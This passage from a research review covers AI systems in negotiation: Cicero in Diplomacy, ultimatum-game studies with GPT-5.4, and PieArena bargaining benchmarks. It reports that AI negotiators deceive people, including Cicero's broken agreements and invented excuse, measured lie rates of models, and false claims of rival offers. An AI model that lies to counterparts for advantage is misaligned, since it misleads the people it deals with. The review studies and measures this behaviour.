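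They also report that Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon afterwards proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and then explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. In another game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

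Goff had already answered this kind of charge for Meta's team in the Reddit session, eight months before the paper. He wrote through the MetaAI_Official account that Cicero only "lied" by accident, and that the team could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. This is possible because Cicero recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message. In the North Sea case, each message could in principle have matched Cicero's plan at the time.

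*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later forum post, rejects this defence as absurd, because a plan that changes every few seconds hardly counts as an intention and the effect on England is the same either way. But the post also criticises Park and colleagues for counting a commitment as honest only if the player means it at the time and keeps it later. By that standard, somebody who changes their mind for a good reason and gives fair warning has still been dishonest.

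Cicero's design allows for other explanations that involve neither a plot nor a change of mind. Its planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates human players fills in the intent for later turns. A promise to stay out of a province for the next few years is therefore based on what a person might typically do, because the planner has not chosen moves that far ahead. The language model could also write something that contradicted the plan. Cicero had a filter for such messages, but it caught only 65% of them in a test on 1,013 messages. None of these components could have stopped the girlfriend message, because intents contain only moves.

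The transcripts show that Cicero made false promises that helped it, and that England would have been right to feel deceived, but they can't show whether Cicero's plan already included the betrayal when it wrote to England. Somebody would have to compare each message with the intent behind it to find out.

### How often Cicero broke its word

Park and colleagues chose examples and did not count how often such things happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues did count, using software that extracts the moves a player promises in a message and checks them against the player's final orders. It flagged these broken commitments:

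| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments | Messages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 35 | 2,276 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 63 | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 53 | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 77 | 13,319 | 0.57% |

People broke their word to each other about twice as often per message as Cicero broke its word to them. But Cicero writes more messages, and many of them promise nothing. Per pair of players, a Cicero agent broke a commitment to a given person about 0.20 times a game, and one person broke a commitment to another about 0.25 times, which is a small difference with numbers this low.

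The detector is also unreliable. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, they found that it had flagged 39, 20 of them correctly (a precision of 0.51), and had missed another eight. The software sometimes invented a move from a short reply such as "Sure". It also misread conditional promises. When Italy promised to do something if it lost Serbia, the software read this as a promise to move to Serbia. False alarms occurred in about 0.4% of honest messages. If they were equally common for all senders, they would make up about half of the flagged messages from Cicero to people but only a quarter of those between people, and Cicero would look more reliable than the table suggests.

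More importantly for the dispute, the detector checks for promises about particular moves and goes back only one message. It misses betrayals of an alliance or of a general agreement to keep a border clear, which several of Park and colleagues' examples involve, so their examples and the low measured rates can both be accurate.

In a sample from four games, experts identified 16 human messages as lies, but the senders had marked 13 of these as true. In one case, England wrote that it was holding London, marked the message as true, and then moved its army to Edinburgh. Presumably many of these players meant what they said and then changed their minds, as Meta said Cicero did. Some may just have marked their messages carelessly.

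On this evidence, "expert liar" is misleading if it suggests that Cicero deceived people more than they deceived each other. "Largely honest" fairly describes how often it kept its promises about moves, at least by the standards of Diplomacy. Lewis's "never intentionally backstab" is a much stronger claim, which a low rate of broken promises can't establish. Cicero also did not label its messages, so it has no figure comparable to the 318 messages that people marked as their own lies.

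People had a much worse impression of Cicero. In the survey, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only 17% said the same of the AIs. However, people were bad at detecting lies. They caught five of the 45 lies they told each other and wrongly suspected 157 other messages. Marking the same number of messages at random would have caught about three lies.

### Checking an offer against the board

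Since people are so bad at spotting lies, the same research group tried to build a tool that could help. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player. When one player proposes a deal, their program calculates three quantities:

- Bait is how much the recipient would gain by going along with the deal, if the proposer keeps the promise.
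- Switch is how much worse off the recipient would be, after going along, if the proposer breaks it.
- Edge is how much the proposer gains when the recipient goes along and the proposer breaks the promise, compared with the recipient sticking to the original plan.

Suppose Italy promises to attack Munich if France leaves Burgundy undefended. France expects to score 15% if it stays put and Italy attacks Munich anyway. If France goes along, it expects 20% if Italy keeps its word and 8% if it doesn't. The bait is the 5 points France gains by going along if Italy is honest, and the switch is the 12 points it loses if Italy breaks its promise. The edge is what Italy gains from France going along when Italy plans to break its promise. If Italy would then score 22% with Burgundy empty and 18% with it defended, the edge is 4 points. An offer with large values for all three is worth checking more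 carefully, even if the message is friendly.

The program combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from earlier games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. When the program flagged a message, it was right 95% of the time. Two methods based on Llama 3.1, an off-the-shelf model, were right less than 15% of the time, and one of them flagged nearly half of all messages. Flagging every message would have been right 8% of the time. However, a detector can get high precision by flagging only the most obvious lies. The test also did not measure whether players who saw the warnings would do better, or whether the method works on a machine's offers.

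In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser and tested it in twelve live games with 41 people, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, the system randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

Beginners took 32.6% of the suggested moves, but experienced players took only 6.4%. Both groups mostly ignored the suggested messages. Players who received both kinds of advice gained the most supply centres, while those who received only messages did slightly worse than average. This fits the view that Cicero's strength is in its moves. Beginners received both kinds of advice in five games. They were eliminated in one and finished the other four with more centres than they started with. That is a good result for people who barely knew the rules, although five games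 is a very small sample.

In one game, a player made what looked like an experienced decision that the adviser had missed. The player, running Italy, had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, the adviser suggested replies that feigned ignorance. The player ignored them and wrote to Turkey instead, having worked out that this conversation mattered more. The player got a Turkish unit to support Warsaw, which then survived Russia's attack.

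Copies of Cicero held roughly half the seats in these games and won eight of the twelve. That is a lower share than the 20 of 24 in the earlier study, but with so few games and more people in each, it isn't good evidence that the advice helped people beat Cicero.

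## How people bargain when the other side is a machine

People lied to Cicero more often than to each other, but the Diplomacy games could not show why. Bargaining experiments can keep the situation the same and change only who is on the other side. Most of them use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Somebody who cared only about money would take any offer above zero, so refusals measure how much money people will give up to retaliate. A person who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to stop the other side from getting $8.

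It isn't obvious whether people will punish a low offer more or less when it comes from a machine. A program doesn't suffer when it loses money, so punishing it may seem pointless. But nobody has to feel bad about punishing it either, and some people may find a low offer from a machine more insulting.

### A three-stage game in Osaka

In March 2026, 78 students at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points with either another student or GPT-5.4, an off-the-shelf OpenAI model (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*). They played a version of the ultimatum game with up to three offers. The first mover makes an offer, which the second mover can accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first mover refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer, and if the second mover refuses that, both get nothing. The players exchange only numbers, so the experiment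 tests offers and refusals but not persuasion.

Delay costs both players, and it costs the second mover more:

| Deal reached in | Value of a point to the first mover | Value of a point to the second mover |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stage 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stage 3 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If both players care only about their own points, and each knows this about the other, working backwards gives the solution. In stage 3 the second mover gains nothing by refusing, so the first mover can keep all 100 points, which are worth 36 by then. The first mover will therefore refuse anything worth less than 36 in stage 2. A point is worth 0.6 to the first mover at that stage, so the second mover has to offer 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36) and keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. In stage 1 the second mover should therefore accept 16, so the first mover should offer exactly that and keep 84, which ends the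 game in the first stage.

Almost nobody played this way. People made 390 opening offers in the experiment, and only two of them were for 16 points or less.

The researchers split the students into three groups of 26. Students in one group played against each other, and those in the other two played against GPT-5.4 and knew it. Everyone played ten rounds, drawing a new role each time, and one randomly chosen round determined their pay at 40 yen a point. GPT-5.4 received the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. It had a record of the current round so far but not of previous rounds.

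In one of the two GPT-5.4 groups, nobody benefited from the machine's points. In the other, each player had a 50% chance of being paid for the points GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against somebody else, so refusing its offer could cost another student money. The instructions mentioned only the effect on a player's own pay, but 24 of the 26 players later said they had known that it could affect others.

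| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, with a person who may benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people refused | 15 of 102 (15%) | 18 of 129 (14%) | 3 of 126 (2%) |
| Games that ended with no deal | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |
| Average points people earned moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
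| Average points people earned moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other and proposed an even split about a third as often. Knowing that another student might get the machine's points did not make them more generous.

Refusals followed a different pattern. People refused low offers about equally often whether a person or GPT-5.4 had made them, but hardly ever when refusing might hurt a third person. This drop can't be due to people protecting their own pay, because the beneficiary rule also halved the chance that a player's own points would count, which left the player with less to lose by refusing. Still, the comparison rests on 18 refusals against three, and each person answered only about five offers, so a few stubborn players could account for much of the gap. The difference remained in a regression that allows for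 this, but the evidence was much weaker than the simple comparison suggests.

GPT-5.4's opening offer was exactly 40 in 253 of the 260 games in which it moved first, so the experiment shows how people respond to a mildly unequal offer from a machine but not how they respond to an insulting one.

All 18 people who refused an offer from GPT-5.4 in the plain version made counteroffers that would have left them with less than they had just turned down, compared with 11 of the 15 who refused an offer from a person. GPT-5.4's habit of offering 40 points also explains this difference, which could be mistaken for extra anger at the machine. Points in the next stage were worth only 0.4 as much, so even a player who refused 40 points and then won all 100 would end up with 40.

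The clearest sign of hostility came in games between two people. The opening offer failed in 15 of these games, and 11 of the 15 ended with nothing for either player. In the plain GPT-5.4 group, 5 of the 38 games with a failed opening offer ended that way. The difference is probably partly because people who had refused another person's offer proposed an average of 27 points for the first mover in return. The first mover needed 60 to match the theoretical value of holding out. GPT-5.4's counteroffers averaged 58.

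### What changed over ten rounds

People's opening offers fell by about 0.9 points a round, or roughly eight points from the first round to the last, and the decline was similar in all three groups. Players evidently learned that moving first was an advantage and used it against both people and the machine.

In both GPT-5.4 groups, second movers refused some offers in the early rounds and almost none in the later ones. The refusal rate changed much less when the offers came from people. By the last five rounds, second movers were more likely to refuse a low offer from a person than one from GPT-5.4, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues had predicted.

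They suggest that experienced players came to see a low offer from a person as deliberate and a low offer from GPT-5.4 as less blameworthy. Another possible reason is that the same students kept meeting in later rounds, so refusing a person's offer might teach that person something. GPT-5.4 started each round with no memory, so it offered 40 again even after a refusal. Nobody told the players that it had no memory, but after a few rounds they could see that refusing didn't change its offer.

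Consistent with this, people who had played GPT-5.4 later reported less anger and disappointment than those who had played other people, and fewer said they had refused unfair offers or retaliated against them. There was also weak evidence that more of them had probed for the lowest offer the other side would accept.

### Do people punish machines more, or less?

Other experiments disagree about whether people negotiate with AI as they do with each other, and *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) calls the evidence mixed.

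In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people refused unfair offers from a human partner more often than the same offers from a computer, according to *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*. They also refused many of the computer's offers, even though no person would have received the larger share. Some refusals therefore express dislike of the unequal outcome itself.

Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found the reverse over 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. Participants refused unfavourable offers more often, and felt worse after receiving them, when the offers came from an AI rather than a person. When an offer gave them the larger share, they refused it more often if it came from a person. One reading is that people feel guilty about taking too much from another person but not from a machine.

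In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) had 480 participants play a version of the ultimatum game, some months before the release of ChatGPT. The second mover could choose, free of charge, to face a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an autonomous AI system acting for a person who did nothing. Most second movers chose a person, and they demanded more money to accept a deal from the autonomous system. The researchers also paid participants for accurately predicting what each kind of opponent would offer. Among those who expected to earn the most from the autonomous system, the overwhelming majority still avoided it, giving up income by their own estimate.

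Two other studies found no general difference. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) tested bargaining algorithms, some that imitated human play and some that maximised their own gains. People mostly treated them like human opponents. In a brain-imaging study, *Differences in other-directed emotion regulation tracks connectivity between amygdala and prefrontal regions*, the fairness of an offer strongly predicted whether people accepted it, but whether the partner was social or non-social made no difference.

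The largest experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), found an effect too small to matter much. In it, 2,905 people played short games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for the other participant, who kept the money. People who knew which decisions came from ChatGPT demanded, on average, at least 4.17 out of 10 from it and 4.12 from a person. With a sample that big, the gap is probably not chance, but it is only half a percent of the money at stake.

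Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results, but none does so completely. Practice may be one, because refusals of GPT-5.4's offers died out over ten rounds in Osaka, while Dvorak and colleagues gave people no feedback. However, Borthakur and colleagues found more punishment of the AI in a game of 21 rounds. The results don't divide by type of machine either. Language models made no overall difference to punishment in Osaka and led to a tiny increase in Dvorak and colleagues' study, while simpler programs reduced punishment in the 2003 experiment and made no general difference in Ozkes and colleagues' study.

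Who gets the machine's money may matter more. In Osaka, refusals nearly vanished when another student might benefit from GPT-5.4's points. Yet in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people avoided an AI system that was also earning money for a person. That person was the proposer the machine was bargaining for, whereas the Osaka student was a bystander. People may spare a bystander but resent somebody who sends a machine to make a low offer. Dvorak and colleagues found some evidence against this idea, since people were about as kind to a partner who had chosen to hand the decision to ChatGPT as to one for whom a random draw had made that choice.

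Ozkes and colleagues also found that participants became more willing to give up a higher payoff of their own when there was a human beneficiary. In Osaka, by contrast, accepting 40 points left players at least as well off as refusing, so the beneficiary rule stopped them from giving up points to punish the machine but didn't get them to give up points for somebody else's benefit.

People don't consider it more appropriate to punish a machine than a person for an unfair offer. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,505 Americans to rate how socially appropriate it would be to refuse ultimatum offers described to them. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others think. Overall, they rated refusing a language model's offer as more appropriate than refusing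 a person's, but the difference came from offers of 6 or more out of 10. For offers of 4 or less, the kind people normally punish, there was no reliable difference.

That result seems to conflict with Borthakur and colleagues' finding that people refuse generous offers from an AI less often. Both could hold if refusing a generous person seems rude, while refusing a generous machine offends nobody. People may then consider it acceptable to refuse the machine without wanting to. The raters also considered it no less appropriate for a language model to punish a person by refusing their offer than for a human to do so.

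### A system that counts on goodwill

The evidence that people give machines less is more consistent than the evidence on punishment. People in Osaka offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points in 100 less than they offered a person, and those in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment offered ChatGPT about 2.8 in 100 less, although Ozkes and colleagues found no general gap. The reduction is small, but goodwill also fell in two other games that Dvorak and colleagues tested. In the trust game, one player can hand over money that triples on the way and hope the other returns some. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do best together by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat.

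| | Toward a person | Toward ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Handed over money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |

These figures may exaggerate the gap, because each participant answered for both a person and ChatGPT, which draws attention to the difference. They also combine two motives, since participants rated ChatGPT as somewhat less trustworthy than people and said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT was deciding, even though a person would receive the money. The distrust was only partly justified, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often returned little in the trust game.

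In nine experiments with social dilemma games, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021, *Algorithm exploitation*) found that people cooperate less with AI agents than with other people and are keen to exploit benevolent ones. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* reports that gender labels can make this worse, as people exploited AI agents labelled as female more than humans with the same label.

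The goodwill depends on what people know about their opponent. Dvorak and colleagues had another group play without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. These players expected others to use ChatGPT a lot, yet behaved as generously as if they were facing a person. Cicero's 2022 league therefore probably measured how people treat a fellow human, including how readily they forgive excuses. An informed opponent may forgive less, but we can't tell from one-off games with small stakes how much this would hurt a model's results over a whole game of Diplomacy.

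This also gives people a reason to hide their use of a machine. Participants handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other side could not find out, compared with 38% when the other side would be told. Adjusting ChatGPT to the personality of the participant it represented did not restore the lost goodwill.

A bargaining system has another way to get a decent share, which is to refuse bad offers. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 outside the live games by sending it every possible opening offer 100 times. When it refused, it usually proposed that the first mover take 60 points, worth 36 at that stage. If the first mover accepts that, the average result of each opening offer is easy to work out:

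| Offer to GPT-5.4 | How often it accepts | First mover's average points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |

A person who knew these numbers would do best by offering in the mid to high 30s. People came close to this, as their offers to GPT-5.4 trended down to about 34 by the last round. Taken one at a time, GPT-5.4's refusals seem to lose it points. When it turns down 24 points and proposes its usual split, the 40 points it keeps are now worth only 16. But if it accepted anything above 16, an opponent who discovered this could offer 17 and keep 83.

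The live games can't show how much of those 34 points people gave out of fairness and how much they gave because they expected a lower offer to be rejected. Repeating the experiment with a version of GPT-5.4 that had to accept every offer, and telling people so, would separate the two motives.

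## How well language models bargain, and whether they adjust

GPT-5.4 and the students in Osaka exchanged only numbers. Most bargaining also involves talk, often about several issues at once, which gives a language model more ways to gain or to make mistakes. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this with cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. It covers negotiations between models, between students, and between students and a model.

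In each case, two negotiators exchange up to six rounds of free-form messages. Each has private instructions that give the value of every possible term and of walking away. Zhu and colleagues call the total surplus from a deal the "pie". Suppose a recruiter values a deal at 70 points and could get 40 without it, while the candidate values it at 90 and could get 30. They gain 30 and 60, so the pie is 90 and the recruiter gets a third of it. If other terms would have produced a pie of 120, they missed a quarter of the possible gains.

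A negotiator can do well by increasing the total value of a deal or by taking a larger share of it. When price is the only issue, the total value is fixed, so only skill at taking a larger share matters.

### GPT-5 against business students

Students took part in three of the cases but faced a model in only two. In the third, Zhu and colleagues scored pairs of students and pairs of models separately.

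| Case | Who bargained with whom | Sessions | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street (price of a property) | Student sellers with GPT-5 as the buyer | 89, of which 68 in the main analysis | GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie |
| Hire Talent (job offer with several terms) | Students with GPT-5, in either role | 55, of which 40 in the main analysis | GPT-5 took 46.2% of the pie |
| SnyderMed (a similar job offer) | Students with students, and each model with a copy of itself | 23 student pairs, 20 per model | Students reached 87.4% of the largest possible pie, GPT-5 96.0% |

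The students presumably knew they were negotiating with an AI agent, since that was the exercise. Their incentives were course credit, personal feedback and a cash lottery.

GPT-5 did best in Main Street, the simplest case. Students negotiated it during the last lecture of their course, and Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned who spoke first and which of two versions of GPT-5 each student faced. One was the off-the-shelf model. The other had a "harness", extra steps in which the model works out what the other side seems to want and then plans the next round. Both versions took significantly more than the students did, and the difference between the two versions was small enough to be chance.

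The 60–40 split is a solid lead, but skill may not explain all of it. The students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Zhu and colleagues report no Main Street negotiations between two students, so buying could simply have been the easier role. They do allow for this when they rank models against each other. In their formula, the first side's expected share of the pie is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂ + γx + φ)).

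Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sides' skills, γx adjusts for who spoke first, and φ is any advantage the case gives to one role. If γx and φ are zero, a skill gap of 0.4 produces a 60–40 split. But equal skills and a φ of 0.4 produce the same split, and researchers could only distinguish the two explanations by running negotiations with the roles reversed.

In Hire Talent, the researchers did assign roles at random. Students did this case as a take-home assignment, right after coaching on how to bargain over several issues, and GPT-5 always had the harness. The students took 53.8% of the pie, which is not statistically distinguishable from half. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even coached students do not reliably outperform GPT-5. That conclusion is fair, but 40 negotiations are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. The students' improvement over Main Street doesn't show that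 coaching worked, because the two cases also differ in subject, roles and setting. Many of the students had presumably already faced GPT-5 in the lecture, and at home they could have asked another model for help.

Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. Their own students all came from one school, and each negotiated with GPT-5 only once per case. The results show how GPT-5 does against capable people who are new to it, but not how it would do if those people came back twenty times to look for a weakness, as expert players did with DORA before their counted games.

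In *Haggling with a bot* (2026), Chen and Huang also had people bargain with language models. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, people playing retailers negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with models playing suppliers. Under most conditions, the results resembled those of human pairs. The models got higher prices and more of the surplus when retailers bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

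A retailer bears inventory risk when it pays for stock before it knows how much it will sell. If it buys 100 coats at $50 and sells 60, it has spent $2,000 on coats it didn't sell. Chen and Huang found that language models did best where there was the least language, which is a little surprising. Perhaps people who could talk explained why a high price was too risky for them, and the models gave way. People may also find the sums difficult, and conversation may give them time to notice a bad deal. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's advantage comes from persuasive writing.

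### Lying, arithmetic and reputation

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models bargain with one another and used language models to label lies in the transcripts. They checked these labels against human annotations, although some bias may remain. The measured lie rate was about 11% for Grok-4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Models often lied more when price was the only issue. The lying rate of OpenAI's o4-mini-high rose from 6% in cases with several issues to 47% in the price-only case. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a price negotiation depends on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival offer or an urgent deadline.

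Models that lied more tended to do slightly better. A model that lied one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more than its opponent took about 1.9 percentage points more of the pie. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the gain. Grok-4 did well while lying relatively little.

Reputation had a similar relationship with results, but in the opposite direction. The judges also rated how each negotiator would come across to others, and a rating one standard deviation better than the opponent's went with about 1.8 points less of the pie. Each negotiation started afresh, so a model never had to bargain with somebody it had already annoyed or deceived. In repeated dealings, gaining two points of the pie by lying would not be worthwhile if the other side then refused the next deal.

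The models' arithmetic varied even more than their honesty. GPT-5.2 got all its calculations right and GPT-5 got 99.6% right, but the older GPT-4.1 got only 5.4% right and Grok-3 15.3%. Grok-3 still achieved middling results, so models can evidently strike reasonable deals while miscalculating their value, though they don't always. ERNIE-4.5, a Chinese model, failed to respect its own walk-away value about 5% of the time, even though the researchers had already screened out models that couldn't walk away when no deal was acceptable.

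The harness also made some models' arithmetic worse, which can make them less accurate about their own interests. In cases with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80% of its calculations right, but only 57% when it also had to track its opponent and plan. Zhu and colleagues think the extra text may overload weaker models.

### Bargaining with a copy

SnyderMed tested how well two negotiators enlarge the pie together. Off-the-shelf GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the student pairs, while several other models did worse:

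| Negotiators | Share of the largest possible pie, off the shelf | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 87.4% | – |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Two copies of Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

With the harness, no model did significantly worse than the students. The harness helped weaker models a lot and made no detectable difference to the best ones, perhaps because they were already doing something similar without it.

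As with DORA in seven-player Diplomacy, a model's success with copies of itself may not carry over to other partners. A model that reaches 96% with a copy might do worse with a person who states their priorities vaguely or in an unexpected order.

Price bargaining between copies is even harder to interpret, as Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis*, show without quite intending to. They used a house sale in which the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more. Neither knew the other's limit, and both knew that the asking price was $240,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of 100 negotiations in each format, and the researchers compared them with existing data from people:

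| Negotiators | Median price when they could talk |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

People settled near the middle of the possible price range, while two of the models settled at the lowest price the seller could accept. Shah and colleagues treat this as a failure to bargain, but it was the best possible price for the buyer. Since the same model played both sides, the price alone can't show whether GPT-4.1-mini is a tough buyer or a weak seller. The transcripts suggest it is a weak seller. Sellers run by three of the four models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions, so a human buyer could learn that price by waiting.

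The study also measures how each side's offers change over time. It fits them to a curve,

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y the offer. The curve starts flat, moves quickly for a while and then flattens again. The middle of its range is d, b is half the total movement, c helps set when the move happens, and a is how fast it happens. The quick phase lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. In a negotiation of T turns, Shah and colleagues define rigidity as 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), the share of the time spent outside that phase. If a is 0.6 and the negotiation takes six turns, the quick phase lasts 2.2 turns and the rigidity is 0.63.

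Human buyers scored 0.64, so they mostly held firm and made their concessions in a short burst. Buyers run by GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008, so they spread any concessions they made over the whole negotiation. Sellers run by the models scored 0.56 to 0.74, much closer to the human sellers' 0.72. These scores are rough because the curve has four adjustable parameters and negotiations averaged only five or six turns.

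Shah and colleagues call d the "anchor", and it is best read as the price around which a side's offers moved. They sometimes describe it as the opening offer, but it can't be that, because the median anchor was $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, and buyers don't normally open above sellers. For people, d was close to the middle of the range, while for every model's buyer it was $225,000.

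### When the balance of power changes

Shah and colleagues then changed how much leverage each side had, by altering its time pressure and what it could get elsewhere. This is a more direct test of adjustment. A seller with another good offer should hold out for more than one who has to sell this week, and a buyer who senses desperation should offer less. The median prices, in versions where the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood, were:

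| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

The seller's bargaining position made no difference to the median price for three models, but with o4-mini the weak seller got more than the strong one. When the researchers removed the details of the house, each of the four models had the same median for strong and weak sellers. The details mattered more than leverage did, raising GPT-4.1-mini's price for both kinds of seller from $225,000 to $232,500.

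This is good evidence that these four models did not turn an advantage into a better price. It doesn't show how much better people would have done, since the human data cover only the ordinary version of the sale. Shah and colleagues also state that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but four small models from one company are too few to support that. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 led clearly on price bargaining, and GPT-5 and its successor calculated far more accurately than GPT-4.1.

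The models also negotiated in a different style from people. People most often listened and asked questions, which was their main approach in 30% of negotiations, compared with under 5% for every model. Asking is one of the few ways to learn the other side's limits. The models relied more on stating a price and conceding gradually, or on building rapport. In 7% of negotiations, o4-mini falsely claimed to have an alternative offer, compared with 3% for people.

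### Equal totals from different trades

A model can also match people's results while bargaining quite differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of purpose-built statistical agents. The groups never mixed, so no person bargained with a machine.

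Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing swaps, three times each, without conversation. Human players were paid a fixed amount plus their gains from one of their two games.

The researchers compared each group's total gain with the most it could have achieved if everyone's values had been known. In the version with three colours, people reached 59% of that maximum and GPT-4o reached 62%, so GPT-4o looks like a fair substitute for a person on totals alone. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 42–45% and the statistical agents reached 74–80%.

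But the trades were very different. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and they usually stood to gain from their offers. The language models often offered several chips for one, sometimes as many as five, and they more often proposed trades that would have left them worse off. Other copies of the model accepted most of these offers. The statistical agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

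Generosity of this kind doesn't lower a group's total. Suppose Ann values blue chips at $0.20 and Bob values them at $0.90. If ten blue chips go from Ann to Bob, the group gains $7.00 whatever Bob pays for them:

| Bob pays | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 green chips ($4.00) | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 3 green chips ($1.50) | −$0.50 | $7.50 | $7.00 |

When copies of a model trade with each other, the model is Ann in one trade and Bob in the next, so it gets back what it gives away. A person in Bob's place would have no reason to return the favour. Qian and colleagues warn that people who realise they are dealing with a generous model may rationally become more aggressive. Nobody tested this in their game, but offering an even swap is clearly not the best response to a player who keeps offering five chips for one.

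GPT-4o also did worse because it agreed to trades too soon. In one example from the study, a player who values blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10 swaps nine red for nine blue and gains $1.80. On the next turn, someone offers ten blue for ten red, which would gain the player $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left. The language models often missed better trades this way. Qian and colleagues tried to fix this by having the models write several offers and choose among them, but it didn't substantially help.

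Both models date from May 2024, so these results are little evidence of how well current models trade. Whatever a model's age, comparing totals from groups of its copies with totals from groups of people can miss how it would do in a game with people.

### Learning from a refusal

The statistical agents did well partly because they adjusted after every turn. Each agent began by treating all the values the other players might have as equally likely. For every trade it could propose, it multiplied its own gain by the chance that somebody would accept, then picked the trade with the highest result. After the others replied, it ruled out the values that didn't fit their replies.

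For example, an agent might offer six green chips, worth $3.00, for ten blue ones. A player who values blue chips at less than $0.30 each gains from the trade and should accept. If a player who has ten blue chips refuses, the agent concludes that the player values them at $0.30 or more each, and may offer more next time.

This works only if the other players accept any trade that leaves them better off. All the agents in the group did, because they ran the same program. A person could turn down a profitable offer to make the agent think they valued blue chips more than they really did, and the agent might then offer a better deal. Like the seeker in the box game, the agent can be misled because it adapts to its opponent.

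The same issue arises in a supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, August 2026), in which language models played both buyers and suppliers. In one version, the supplier doesn't know whether the buyer faces high or low demand. It has only a starting probability and must infer the rest from how the buyer bargains. At each turn, the supplier writes a message to the buyer and a private note of its reasoning and its current belief about the buyer.

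Suppose the supplier starts with a 50% estimate that the buyer has high demand, and a high-demand buyer would accept a certain offer 80% of the time but a low-demand buyer only 20%. After a refusal, the supplier should lower its estimate to 20%. If the estimate in its private notes stayed at 50%, it would be ignoring its opponent. But a good bargainer also has to allow for bluffing, because a high-demand buyer could refuse once to make a supplier that always drops to 20% think demand is low.

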